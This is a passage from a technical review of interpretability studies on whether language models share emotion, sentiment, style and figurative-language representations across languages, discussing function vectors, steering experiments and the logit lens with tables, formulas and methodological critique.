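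On average, two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.09). The similarity to the speech results may be a coincidence, since the models, scores and concepts all differ. But the translated sentences have the same content in every language, so unmatched data cannot be the only reason neuron sets overlap so little. Sharing was highest in the middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 17 of 24, and grew during training. Riemenschneider and Frank interpret this growth as the model gradually merging separate representations because its capacity is limited.

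These neurons also had effects across languages. Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 neurons for a Spanish concept to their typical values and let the model write without any other prompt. Early in training, it mostly wrote about the concept in Spanish, but by the end it mostly wrote in English, and the Spanish neurons for joy led to phrases such as "Simple joy to everybody". Vision-language models show a similar gap between overlap and effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 between emotion vectors from text and from images, although both kinds steer the models in similar ways.

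The BLOOM result is only suggestive about emotion in text. Joy is the only emotion among the published examples, and the neurons may represent the meaning of the word "joy" rather than a joyful tone. One sample text from the Chinese joy neurons is an enthusiastic comment about someone's photographs that never mentions joy. This hints that the neurons represent something broader than the word, but it is a single example.

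## Carrying an emotion-recognition task vector from one language to another

Emotion vectors and emotion neurons vary with the emotion in a text, but a model also needs to represent its task, such as naming that emotion rather than translating the text. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for this task in one language and added it while the model processed text in another. Vectors from other languages helped almost as much as vectors from the target language. This is good evidence that the models share a task representation across languages, but weak evidence that they share representations of anger or joy.

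### How to make a function vector

A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). Much of the information about the task passes through a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) added up the average outputs of these heads and called the result a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task without examples (zero-shot). In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, it raised average zero-shot accuracy on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, from 5.5% to 57.5%.

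They found the heads by causal mediation, which here means changing one head at a time and measuring the effect on the answer. They first shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot → cold, big → small" might become "hot → small, big → cold". They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$, $\bar a_{\ell j}$ its average over correct prompts, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ the probability of the right answer $y$ after a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. The head's average indirect effect over the set $\tilde P$ of shuffled prompts is

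$$\text{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|\tilde P|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P}\Big(f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]\Big)$$

Xue and colleagues did not search for heads with emotion examples. They used a task in which the model picks out one word from a list of five by whether it names a concept or an object, relying on the earlier finding that the same heads serve many tasks. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effects in Qwen3-8B and the top five in the instruct version of Llama 3.1-8B. They then gave the model prompts $P^L$ with five solved emotion examples in language $L$, summed the average outputs of the selected heads $\mathcal A$, and added the sum to the residual stream:

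$$v_{\text{task}}^{L} = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\frac{1}{|P^L|}\sum_{p\in P^L} a_{\ell j}(p), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_{\text{task}}^{L}$$

Todd and colleagues added their vectors at a single layer, and their sentiment vector had little effect in GPT-J. Xue and colleagues added theirs at the layers that contain the selected heads. They found small gains when these heads spanned only one or two layers, and concluded that complex tasks need several layers. But the number of layers grew with the number of heads, so it's unclear which mattered.

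### Transfer between five languages

The texts come from a dataset in more than 30 languages that Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) present in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*. Xue and colleagues used only English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, which are all well resourced, so it's unknown whether the vectors would transfer to the dataset's many low-resource languages. Each text can have several emotions or none. These are the macro-F1 scores (in percent) for Qwen with a zero-shot prompt that explains the task and lists the possible labels:

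| Source of vector | English texts | German texts | Chinese texts | Spanish texts | Russian texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| German | 50.5 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Spanish | 54.4 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 52.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 62.3 | 74.5 |

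The English vector raised the German score from 16.9 to 44.1 and the Chinese score from 18.4 to 44.2, slightly more than the German and Chinese vectors did. Averaged over the five languages, the score was 33.1 without a vector, 55.3 with the target language's own vector and 54.3 with a vector from another language. A vector from another language therefore gave about 96% of the gain from the target language's own vector. Llama's scores rose less but followed the same pattern, averaging 24.1, 40.2 and 39.5.

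English has no special role as a source. In Qwen, the Spanish vector did about as well as the English one, and the Russian vector worked as well on Chinese texts as the Chinese vector did. In Llama, the English vector was the least effective of the five, even on English texts.

### Prompts with distractor labels

Xue and colleagues also tested a prompt that makes the task harder to guess by leaving out the explanation and listing colours and nations as possible answers alongside the emotions. Without a vector, Qwen's score fell to 0.6 in English and 0.0 in Chinese, and no language scored above 8.0. With vectors, scores ranged from 35.6 to 64.6 across all 25 combinations of source and target language.

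The researchers describe some of the scores without vectors as close to random prediction, but random emotion labels would do much better. Suppose that each emotion is present in a fifth of the texts and the model picks one of six answers at random. Its precision for each emotion is then 1/5 and its recall 1/6, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac16}{\frac15+\frac16} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%$$

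A score near zero therefore means Qwen hardly ever answered with a suitable emotion word. In one published example, Qwen answered "yellow" to a sentence about a heart that dropped. With a task vector, it answered "fear".

The scoring makes this problem worse, because the researchers counted only the first token of each zero-shot answer. A model that answered "The emotion is fear" would get no credit. This probably also explains some of the low scores with the normal prompt. Qwen scored 16.9 in German, no better than the guessing level above, but 64.1 when the prompt contained five German examples. It could evidently recognise emotions in German but didn't answer in the expected form.

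Llama's results also suggest that its score depends heavily on the form of its answers. Without a vector, it scored 21.9 on Russian with the normal prompt and 35.5 with the distractors. Irrelevant labels are unlikely to make Russian emotions easier to recognise, but the different prompt may have made Llama more likely to start its answer with a label.

### Adding the vector to solved examples

In a further test, the prompt contained five solved examples in the source language, and the researchers added that language's vector as well. The natural baseline is the same prompt without the vector. This table shows Qwen's macro-F1 with the vector and, in brackets, the change from that baseline:

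| Language of examples and vector | English texts | German texts | Chinese texts | Spanish texts | Russian texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.6 (+1.0) | 59.1 (+13.9) | 50.3 (+1.3) | 72.2 (+3.4) | 67.7 (+1.8) |
| German | 60.2 (−1.4) | 64.6 (+0.5) | 55.3 (+1.6) | 71.4 (+0.9) | 75.0 (+1.0) |
| Chinese | 57.3 (+4.4) | 44.3 (−1.0) | 53.5 (−0.6) | 62.5 (+8.5) | 73.7 (+6.0) |
| Spanish | 59.8 (+0.6) | 55.7 (+2.4) | 54.7 (+4.3) | 76.0 (+4.4) | 78.4 (+1.0) |
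| Russian | 52.6 (+0.8) | 43.2 (−1.7) | 55.9 (+2.9) | 63.4 (+7.5) | 76.2 (+2.3) |

In few-shot prompts, the average gain is 2.6 points and the median 1.6, far below the gains in zero-shot prompts. Xue and colleagues write that the vectors improve few-shot results consistently, but four of the 25 scores fell, including those for German texts with Chinese or Russian examples. These drops are small compared with the variation between runs, so the vectors probably failed to help in those cases rather than doing harm.

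Spanish vectors gave the best Russian result, 78.4, compared with 73.9 for Qwen with Russian examples and no vector. Most of this advantage comes from the Spanish examples, which gave 77.4 without a vector.

The language of the examples matters much more than the language of the vector. Without vectors, Qwen scored 64.1 on German texts with German examples, but only 44.9 to 53.3 with examples in other languages. In the zero-shot test, all five vectors brought German to between 41.3 and 44.1, and the German vector was not the best of them. The German examples therefore seem to contain useful information that even the German vector lacks. It could be how Germans express emotions, or just how many labels the annotators tended to give each text. (The zero-shot and few-shot scores are not strictly comparable, because the few-shot answers could be up to ten tokens long and name several emotions.)

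### A shared task or shared emotions?

The researchers add the same task vector whether a text is angry or joyful, so the vector can't indicate which emotion is present. The model has to identify the emotion from the text, and it may do so using separate emotion directions for each language.

Averaging also removes most of what distinguishes one emotion from another. Suppose for simplicity that each text has one emotion. If $u_e$ is the average summed output of the selected heads for texts with emotion $e$, and $p_e$ is the share of such texts, the function vector is $\sum_e p_e u_e$. When Sofroniew and colleagues make emotion vectors, they subtract a similar average to isolate each emotion, so the function vector is roughly the part they discard.

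A task vector could raise accuracy substantially without changing how the model represents emotions. If a model answers with an emotion word for only 30% of texts, and picks the right emotion in 60% of those cases, its accuracy is 18%. A vector that makes it always answer with an emotion word could raise this to 60%.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw a similar distinction between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies the task from the examples and applies what it already knows, while in task learning it picks up a new mapping from texts to labels. They found that models can do reasonably well with task recognition alone, even when the examples have wrong labels.

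Function vectors for classification may work mainly through task recognition. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads whose outputs point towards the set of possible labels, and for heads that favour the correct label over the others. Removing the first group reduced the share of answers within the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the second group reduced that share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%. Vectors built from the first group raised zero-shot classification to few-shot level, and those from the second group had weaker effects. These tests did not compare languages, but they make it plausible that the emotion vector mainly contributes the instruction to answer with an emotion label.

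There is some evidence that the vector does more than make Qwen more willing to name an emotion. When Xue and colleagues added vectors to few-shot prompts, both missed cases and false alarms decreased for anger and disgust. Greater willingness to answer "anger" would, alone, reduce missed cases but increase false alarms. However, they pooled the five languages, so the result could also come from more "anger" answers in one language and fewer in another. For joy, false alarms increased along with correct answers, which looks more like greater willingness to answer "joy".

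Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors contain more than a list of likely answers. When they replaced the antonym vector with one built to promote the same top 100 words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. An emotion vector might likewise trigger a computation that identifies the emotion in a text. If the English vector also triggers it for Chinese texts, the two languages probably share some of that computation, but the emotion directions that feed into it could still differ between them.

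Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, made vectors from examples of English words translated into a single language, such as French. These vectors also made correct translations into other languages, including Hindi and Japanese, more likely. They seem to represent "translate" more strongly than "into French". This doesn't show that the model uses the same representation for French and Hindi. Similarly, if an emotion-recognition vector works in several languages, that doesn't show that the model represents emotions the same way in each.

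### English instructions and labels

The vectors from different languages are very similar, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. Xue and colleagues take this as support for a shared representation. But the published prompts for German texts use English instructions and labels, as does the few-shot template. If the other languages follow the same pattern, all five vectors come from prompts with the same layout, possible answers and final words before the answer, and only the example texts differ in language.

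Prompts that share a template could produce high cosines even for different tasks. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and causes. In Llama 3.1-70B, vectors for different relations had a mean cosine of 0.90 when their prompts used the same question type. Vectors for the *same* relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. A cosine of 0.95 between German and Chinese emotion vectors may therefore reflect the shared template more than the shared task. A vector for another task with the same layout, such as naming a text's topic, would provide the missing baseline.

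Changing the language of the answers might also weaken the transfer. Opiełka and colleagues found that, in the larger models, vectors from French antonym examples pushed the answer towards French words and vectors from English examples pushed it towards English ones. If the German examples had used labels such as *Wut* (anger) and *Freude* (joy), the German vector might have made the model answer an English prompt in German. Xue and colleagues could test this by translating the whole prompt, including the labels.

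The best way to separate the two readings is to shuffle the emotion labels among the English examples before making the vector. The examples would still show the format and the possible answers, but not which texts go with which emotions. If the resulting vector raised German and Chinese scores as much as the original, the benefit would come from recognising the task. A clearly smaller gain would suggest that something about the link between texts and emotions also transfers. A simpler check is to restrict the model's answers to the emotion labels, with and without the vector. If most of the gain disappears, the vector was mainly getting the model to answer with a label.

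Neither control would directly show that languages share emotion representations. To show that, researchers would need to make a vector for one emotion, such as anger, from English texts and test whether it makes the model more likely to identify anger in Chinese texts without making it more likely to identify other emotions.

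## Steering sentiment and style across languages

Researchers can investigate whether languages share a direction for a sentiment or style by making a vector for it in one language and checking whether it changes what the model writes in another. A task vector can't be used for this because it is the same for angry and joyful texts. Researchers have tested vectors for positive and negative sentiment, a cheerful style and figures of speech. These vectors usually have some effect across languages, but it is often unclear how much of that effect is specific to the intended property.

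### How steering by addition works

To steer a model, researchers replace an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ as the model generates text, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The vector $v$ is usually the model's average activation on texts that have a property minus its average activation on texts that lack it. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

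*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) used such averages to steer sentiment, emotion and writing style. The procedure requires no training, unlike the steering module of Reichman and colleagues, which could learn its effect on the output.

The value of $\alpha$ means little unless one knows the lengths of the vector and the activation. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, scale the vector so that a strength of 1 makes it as long as a typical activation at that layer. If the two are at right angles, adding the vector turns the activation by 45 degrees, which is a large change. In one test, they steered Qwen3-8B towards metaphor at layer 14 while it continued up to 100 plain English image captions:

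| Strength | Continuations with a metaphor | Mean coherence (0 to 4) | Coherence below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 3.98 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 65.0% | 3.93 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 51.2% | 3.38 | 11.0% |
| 2.0 | 45.5% | 0.94 | 70.1% |

Without steering, 35.0% of continuations had a metaphor. A steering strength of 0.5 barely changed that rate, and at 2.0 most of the text was incoherent. The layer mattered as much as the strength. At a strength of 1.0, the rate was 65.0% at layer 14, 40.5% at layer 17 and 16.9% at layer 20, which is below the unsteered rate. Someone who tested only layer 20 might have concluded that the model has no usable metaphor direction. Sarcasm never exceeded 1% at layer 14, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

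Some researchers add vectors at every layer instead. Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, found that adding a vector at a single layer can be enough to switch the output from English to Finnish, unless that layer is very late in the model. But a vector added at only one layer has to be much stronger, and the earlier the layer, the stronger it has to be.

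### Spanish and Chinese sentiment from English words

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early cross-lingual test in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They proposed that models represent inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever the language. If so, a sentiment vector from English words should also steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text.

They subtracted the activation for "Bad" from the activation for "Good" at layer 17 of Llama-2 and Llama-3, multiplied the difference by 5, and added it at the start of the text. For comparison, they made vectors from "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and from 好 and 坏 in Chinese. The models then continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. A classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations, with higher scores for more positive text:

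| Model and language | No vector | Towards negative, own language / English | Towards positive, own language / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 / 0.139 | 0.175 / 0.159 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 / 0.161 | 0.153 / 0.179 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.143 / 0.097 | 0.164 / 0.149 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.117 / 0.156 | 0.359 / 0.227 |

Wu, Yu and colleagues call cross-lingual steering "consistently successful". The direction of the changes supports this claim, since the English vector moved the score as intended in all eight cases. If the vector had no effect, the three scores for each combination of model and language would fall in the expected order one time in six, and the scores for all four combinations would do so about once in 1,300.

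The changes are tiny, however. In Llama-3, the English vector moved the score by 0.001 to 0.017, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.022 or more. With ten runs per condition, none of these four changes is clearly different from zero on its own. The English vector had larger effects in Llama-2, but only towards negative sentiment.

The comparison between English and own-language vectors is similarly uncertain. The Chinese vector for positive sentiment made Llama-3's text slightly more negative. In Llama-2 it had the largest effect, but average perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 15 to 546, so some of the output was probably gibberish. Leaving out that case, the average change in the intended direction was similarly small for own-language vectors (0.025) and English ones (0.022).

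A vector from one pair of words can also contain more than sentiment. Leino and Karlgren saw an extreme case when they used a single translated sentence about printers to make a vector for switching to Finnish. When asked why veins look blue, the model explained in fluent Finnish how inkjet printers make blue ink. Averaging over many examples reduces this problem. To reduce the risk of mere word matching, Wu, Yu and colleagues used activations from the middle of the model rather than the vectors that represent output words. But "good" and "bueno" are translations of each other, so similar activations for the two words may reflect shared word meaning rather than a shared representation of positive tone.

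Later work further supports the idea of a shared space, though not specifically for sentiment. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that steering a model's processing towards the shared space improved multilingual reasoning and made answers more consistent with those in English.

### Valence vectors from long word lists

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues obtained much larger effects on sentiment in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (November 2026). They made their vectors from a lexicon of words with human valence ratings between 0 and 1, subtracting the average activation of words rated below 0.2 from that of words rated above 0.8. One vector used only English words, and the other combined word lists from eleven languages. Both represent valence, one dimension of emotion, so the study comes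 close to testing an emotion vector across languages, but it doesn't distinguish anger from sadness.

The three models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, were small base models. Adding the whole vector often produced gibberish in preliminary tests with Qwen and Llama, so the researchers trained a classifier to separate positive from negative words and changed only the neurons the classifier used. They added the vector at the latest token each time the model generated another token.

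The models continued neutral prompts such as "He turned on the computer". The researchers had written 1,000 of these in English and machine-translated them into the other languages. A continuation counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and a separate program found that it was in the right language. These are the success rates in percent, with the English vector first and the multilingual one second:

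| Language | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 / 94.3 | 44.5 / 45.1 | 66.4 / 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 / 90.5 | 45.4 / 46.1 | 53.8 / 53.4 |
| Chinese | 86.8 / 86.2 | 53.4 / 48.0 | 34.3 / 33.1 |
| Japanese | 80.2 / 76.8 | 23.9 / 23.5 | 20.8 / 18.9 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 / 82.0 | 42.9 / 46.8 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Icelandic | 62.3 / 66.8 | 12.1 / 10.9 | 20.0 / 23.1 |
| Estonian | 78.0 / 77.8 | 19.2 / 23.5 | 22.1 / 25.4 |
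| Basque | 54.7 / 60.7 | 9.2 / 12.2 | 19.6 / 20.4 |

Gemma's continuations were mostly neutral without steering, so success rates of 78% in Estonian and 87% in Chinese with an English vector are good evidence that its valence direction works across languages. The other two models responded less, even in English. (Success was generally lowest in the three low-resource languages, Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese.)

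Laurent and colleagues conclude that multilingual vectors work better than English ones in languages with less training data. For Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque, the multilingual vector performed better in eight of twelve comparisons, often by a few points. For each combination of vector, model and language, the researchers chose the set of layers with the highest success rate, which makes such small differences harder to interpret.

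They also found that the English vector was more likely to produce incoherent text at full strength, particularly in Qwen and Llama. They suspect that the English vector is longer and that combining languages shortens it. Simple geometry supports this. If $n$ languages have equally long valence vectors and every pair has a cosine of $c$, the length of their average relative to a single vector is

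$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

If eleven language vectors have equal length and a pairwise cosine of 0.5, their average is 26% shorter than each of them. The multilingual vector may therefore be more stable simply because it steers the model less strongly at the same $\alpha$. Scaling the multilingual and single-language vectors to the same length would separate the effect of direction from that of strength.

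The study doesn't steer Estonian text with a vector from Estonian words, for example, so it can't show how much less effective an English vector is than a native one. The word lists are also machine translations of the English lexicon that keep the English ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the multilingual vector therefore reflects an English view of what is pleasant. If Estonian speakers feel differently about a word, neither vector would reflect the difference.

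### A jolly style in Finnish

Leino and Karlgren tested whether style vectors made only from English text would work in Finnish, which is unrelated to English. They used a chat version of Poro 34B, a model trained on both languages. They took 157 informal passages from English podcast transcripts and had Mistral Large 2 rewrite each one twice, once in a more formal style and once in an exaggeratedly cheerful style they call "jolly". From these passages they made one vector for conversational style and one for jolly style.

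They added the vectors at every layer and then restored each activation to its original length. With $u$ the control vector and $a$ its strength, the new activation is

$$h' = \frac{\|h\|}{\|h+a u\|}\,(h+a u)$$

Because the activation's original length is restored, steering changes only its direction. Steering can still damage the output. At a strength of 0.07, one conversational English answer ended in an endless repetition of "you're gonna", so the experiments used 0.05 for that style and 0.08 for the jolly one. Both values were chosen by looking at English answers.

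The model answered the same 100 questions in English and Finnish. Mistral Large 2 then judged whether the steered or unsteered answer fitted the style better. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a change of verdict counted as a tie.

| Style | English answers: wins (ties) | Finnish answers: wins (ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Jolly | 98% (1%) | 96% (3%) |
| Conversational | 92% (7%) | 83% (12%) |

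The jolly vector worked almost equally often in both languages. But a win requires only a noticeable difference, so the effect could be weaker in Finnish even with win rates this close to 100%. Rating how cheerful each answer is would be more informative. The study also did not compare the vector with vectors from Finnish text or with random vectors.

Jolly style is the closest thing to an emotion in this study, but it may transfer partly through symbols that both languages use. The published Finnish example about ugly ducklings contains five emojis, including a purple heart and a rainbow. A vector that makes emojis and exclamation marks more likely could make the output seem jollier in any language without affecting how the model represents joy. The example also has cheerful Finnish wording, with ducklings that dance, sing and make the world beautiful, so symbols are probably not the whole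 explanation.

Conversational style depends more on the conventions of a particular language than sentiment does. The steered Finnish was sometimes ungrammatical, but the judge still counted at least one such answer as a win. The English vector may have contained features of casual English speech, such as fillers and loose sentence structure, that don't carry over well to Finnish.

### Figures of speech in six languages

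Liu and colleagues made a comparison with native vectors, which the Finnish and valence experiments did not. They studied metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, although Spanish and German had no suitable sarcasm data. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B.

For each language and figure of speech, the researchers averaged the model's activations over up to 500 human-labelled examples and subtracted the average over the same number of literal image captions in that language. They scaled each resulting vector to the same length and added it at one layer while the model processed a caption and an instruction to continue it. A language model then classified whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. On 800 English and Chinese outputs, its labels matched a human annotator's 93.5% of the time.

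Steering raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech, source language and target language. The rate rose significantly in 233 cases and fell significantly in six. Metaphor gained the most (17.2 points), followed by idiom (5.6), irony (5.1) and sarcasm (1.0). Steering also reduced fluency. In Qwen3-8B, the share of outputs with a coherence score below 2 rose from 1.5% to 20.9%.

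For the three figures of speech available in all languages, English vectors had the smallest average effect on other languages in Qwen3-32B and Ministral, and the second smallest in Qwen3-8B. Bengali vectors had the largest effect in Qwen3-8B, with an average gain of 22.6 points compared with 7.2 for English. Each source language's average excludes its own text, which raises Bengali's average because Bengali text hardly responds to steering in that model. But if all sources were equally good, the averages would be about 15.6 for Bengali and 11.4 for English, so this explains only a minor part of the gap. The results are some evidence against the idea that figurative language has an English-centred representation, but Bengali vectors may have a larger effect because the Bengali examples contrast more sharply with captions.

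### Splitting a vector into a shared part and a remainder

To find out why the vectors transfer, Liu and colleagues split each language's vector in two. Let $\hat v_g$ be the vector for metaphor, say, in target language $g$, scaled to length 1. The shared direction is the average of the metaphor vectors from all other languages, again scaled to length 1:

$$m_g = \text{norm}\Big(\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat v_{g'}\Big)$$

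The remainder is what is left of the target language's vector after removing its component along $m_g$:

$$r_g = \text{norm}\big(\hat v_g - (\hat v_g\cdot m_g)\,m_g\big)$$

In the earlier example, the joy vectors are (2, 1) for English and (1, 2) for French, with a cosine of 0.8. With French as the only other language, the shared direction for English is the French vector scaled to length 1, or (0.45, 0.89). The English vector at length 1 is (0.89, 0.45), and subtracting 0.8 times the scaled French vector leaves (0.54, −0.27), which has length 0.6. The last step scales this remainder up to length 1, so it gets a stronger push in the experiment than it has as part of the original vector. Any weak effect would therefore not be due to the remainder's small original size.

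The researchers then steered each target language with its own vector, the shared direction and the remainder, all at the same strength. These are the percentages of continuations with the intended figure, averaged over the four models:

| Target language | No vector | Own vector | Mean of other languages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 13.8 |
| Chinese | 14.9 | 23.8 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
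| Bengali | 3.0 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Spanish | 9.9 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 8.1 |
| Italian | 12.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| German | 12.5 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 15.7 |

Across all languages, steering with a language's own vector raised the rate by 8.9 points, compared with 10.2 for the mean of the other languages' vectors and 2.8 for the remainder. The mean matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, while the remainder did worse than the language's own vector in all 24.

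The researchers separated the part of each vector that the languages share from the rest, then measured how each part affects the text. This is the most direct test so far of how much of a representation is shared. Two languages' vectors can have a high cosine similarity without the model using what they share, and the rest of the vector may still have an effect when transfer succeeds.

The averages hide large differences between languages. In English and Spanish, the remainder had no positive effect, so everything useful in those vectors seems to be shared. In Chinese and Italian, the remainder kept about 60% of the effect of the language's own vector. In Bengali, the remainder worked better than the mean of the other languages. The mean beat the language's own vector in every model for English, Spanish and German, but matched or beat it in only three of twelve cases for Chinese, Italian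 and Bengali.

Some of these differences may come from the data. The English and Spanish metaphors come from the same collection, and the Italian ones from a different archive. Subtracting the other languages' mean from the English vector may therefore also remove quirks of the collection it shares with Spanish, while quirks of the Italian archive would stay in the Italian remainder. The metaphor results fit this explanation. The English and Spanish remainders lowered the metaphor rate below the unsteered level in all four models, and the Italian remainder raised it in all four, by as much as 48 points in Qwen3-8B.

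Noise may also help explain why the mean did so well. The mean draws on up to five languages, and so on about five times as many examples as the own-language vector, so accidental features of single datasets tend to cancel. The remainder keeps all the accidental features of its own dataset. A fairer comparison would use own-language vectors built from several corpora and as many examples as the mean uses. The remainder is also not purely language-specific, because removing a single average direction doesn't remove everything that two languages share. Whatever Italian shares only with Spanish could largely remain.

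### Is the shared part specific to metaphor?

The shared direction could represent metaphor itself or something more general, such as lively writing. Liu and colleagues tested this for English and Chinese by steering with the mean of the vectors for the other figures of speech. For metaphor, for example, they averaged the vectors for idiom, irony and sarcasm from the other languages. The intended figure appeared in 16.1% of continuations without steering, 25.3% with the mean for the intended figure and 22.8% with the mean for the others. About 73% of the gain therefore didn't depend on using the right figure of speech. The two means worked equally well in Llama and Ministral, but the matching one was about five points better in the two Qwen models.

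The choice of baseline probably explains much of this. Every vector is computed by subtracting a baseline of image captions, which are short, flat descriptions, so all of the vectors contain whatever distinguishes more expressive writing from a caption. Sun and colleagues' emotion vectors have a similar problem because their baseline is neutral text.

In a small test of metaphor with Qwen3-8B, the researchers used 50 pairs of sentences per language. Each pair had a metaphor and a literal sentence with about the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and a plain statement that the words hurt, so differences in topic or genre can hardly explain the results. The Chinese vector raised the metaphor rate in English from 30% to 83%, while the English vector raised it to 76%. In Chinese, the English vector raised the rate from 49% to 83%, while the Chinese vector raised it to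 86%. However, the same language model wrote the pairs and judged the results, and the researchers did not repeat the split into mean and remainder with these vectors.

These results on figures of speech don't show how much of an emotion representation is shared across languages. A metaphor can express grief, joy or no emotion, and sarcasm, which usually conveys a hostile attitude, barely responded to steering. Emotion representations could be more widely shared than those for figures of speech, because emotions depend less on fixed expressions. They could also be less widely shared, if languages categorize emotions differently.

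The same split would also work for emotions. Researchers could make vectors for anger, fear, sadness and joy in each language from texts of the same genre, subtracting that language's average over the four emotions rather than its average over neutral text. They could then steer Hindi stories with the mean anger vector of the other languages and with the remainder of the Hindi anger vector. The most informative control would be the mean fear vector. If it made the stories as angry as the mean anger vector did, that would be evidence of a shared direction for negative or intense emotion, but not of one specific to anger.

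## Whether processing passes through an English-like space

Vectors for sentiment and style usually have some effect in languages other than the one they came from, which fits both a language-neutral space and one centred on English. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining the middle layers, and some have concluded that models "think in English". That phrase can mean that English words are readable from middle-layer activations, that English has shaped the space all languages share, or that the model needs English to process other languages. There is good evidence that English words are readable in models trained mostly on English, and moderate evidence that English has shaped the shared space. None of the experiments below shows that a model needs English as an intermediate step, and some suggest that it doesn't.

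### How the logit lens works

A model normally predicts the next token from its last activation. It normalises that activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

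$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower). The last layer correctly predicted 花, but in intermediate layers the lens favoured the English word "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

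The obvious explanation is that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. But the lens could give the same result without any English step. Imagine activations with only three numbers. The first is negative for English and positive for Chinese, the second measures how strongly the concept of a flower is present, and the third holds everything else. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, with the row (−1, 2, 0) for "flower" and (1, 1, 0) for 花. Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives:

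| Activation | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (0, 3, 10) | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| Late layer: (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 5% |

The middle activation is neither English nor Chinese, because its first number is 0. "Flower" still gets 95% because its row in $U$ gives more weight to the concept. In this example, the English bias is in the output matrix rather than the activation. The lens also misses the third number, even though it is the largest.

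### Three phases in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues tested the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word, or fill a gap in a sentence such as 'A "___" is used to play sports like soccer and basketball'. For the Chinese tests, the researchers chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly. They also tested German, French and Russian.

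When the largest model translated into Chinese, its 80 layers went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
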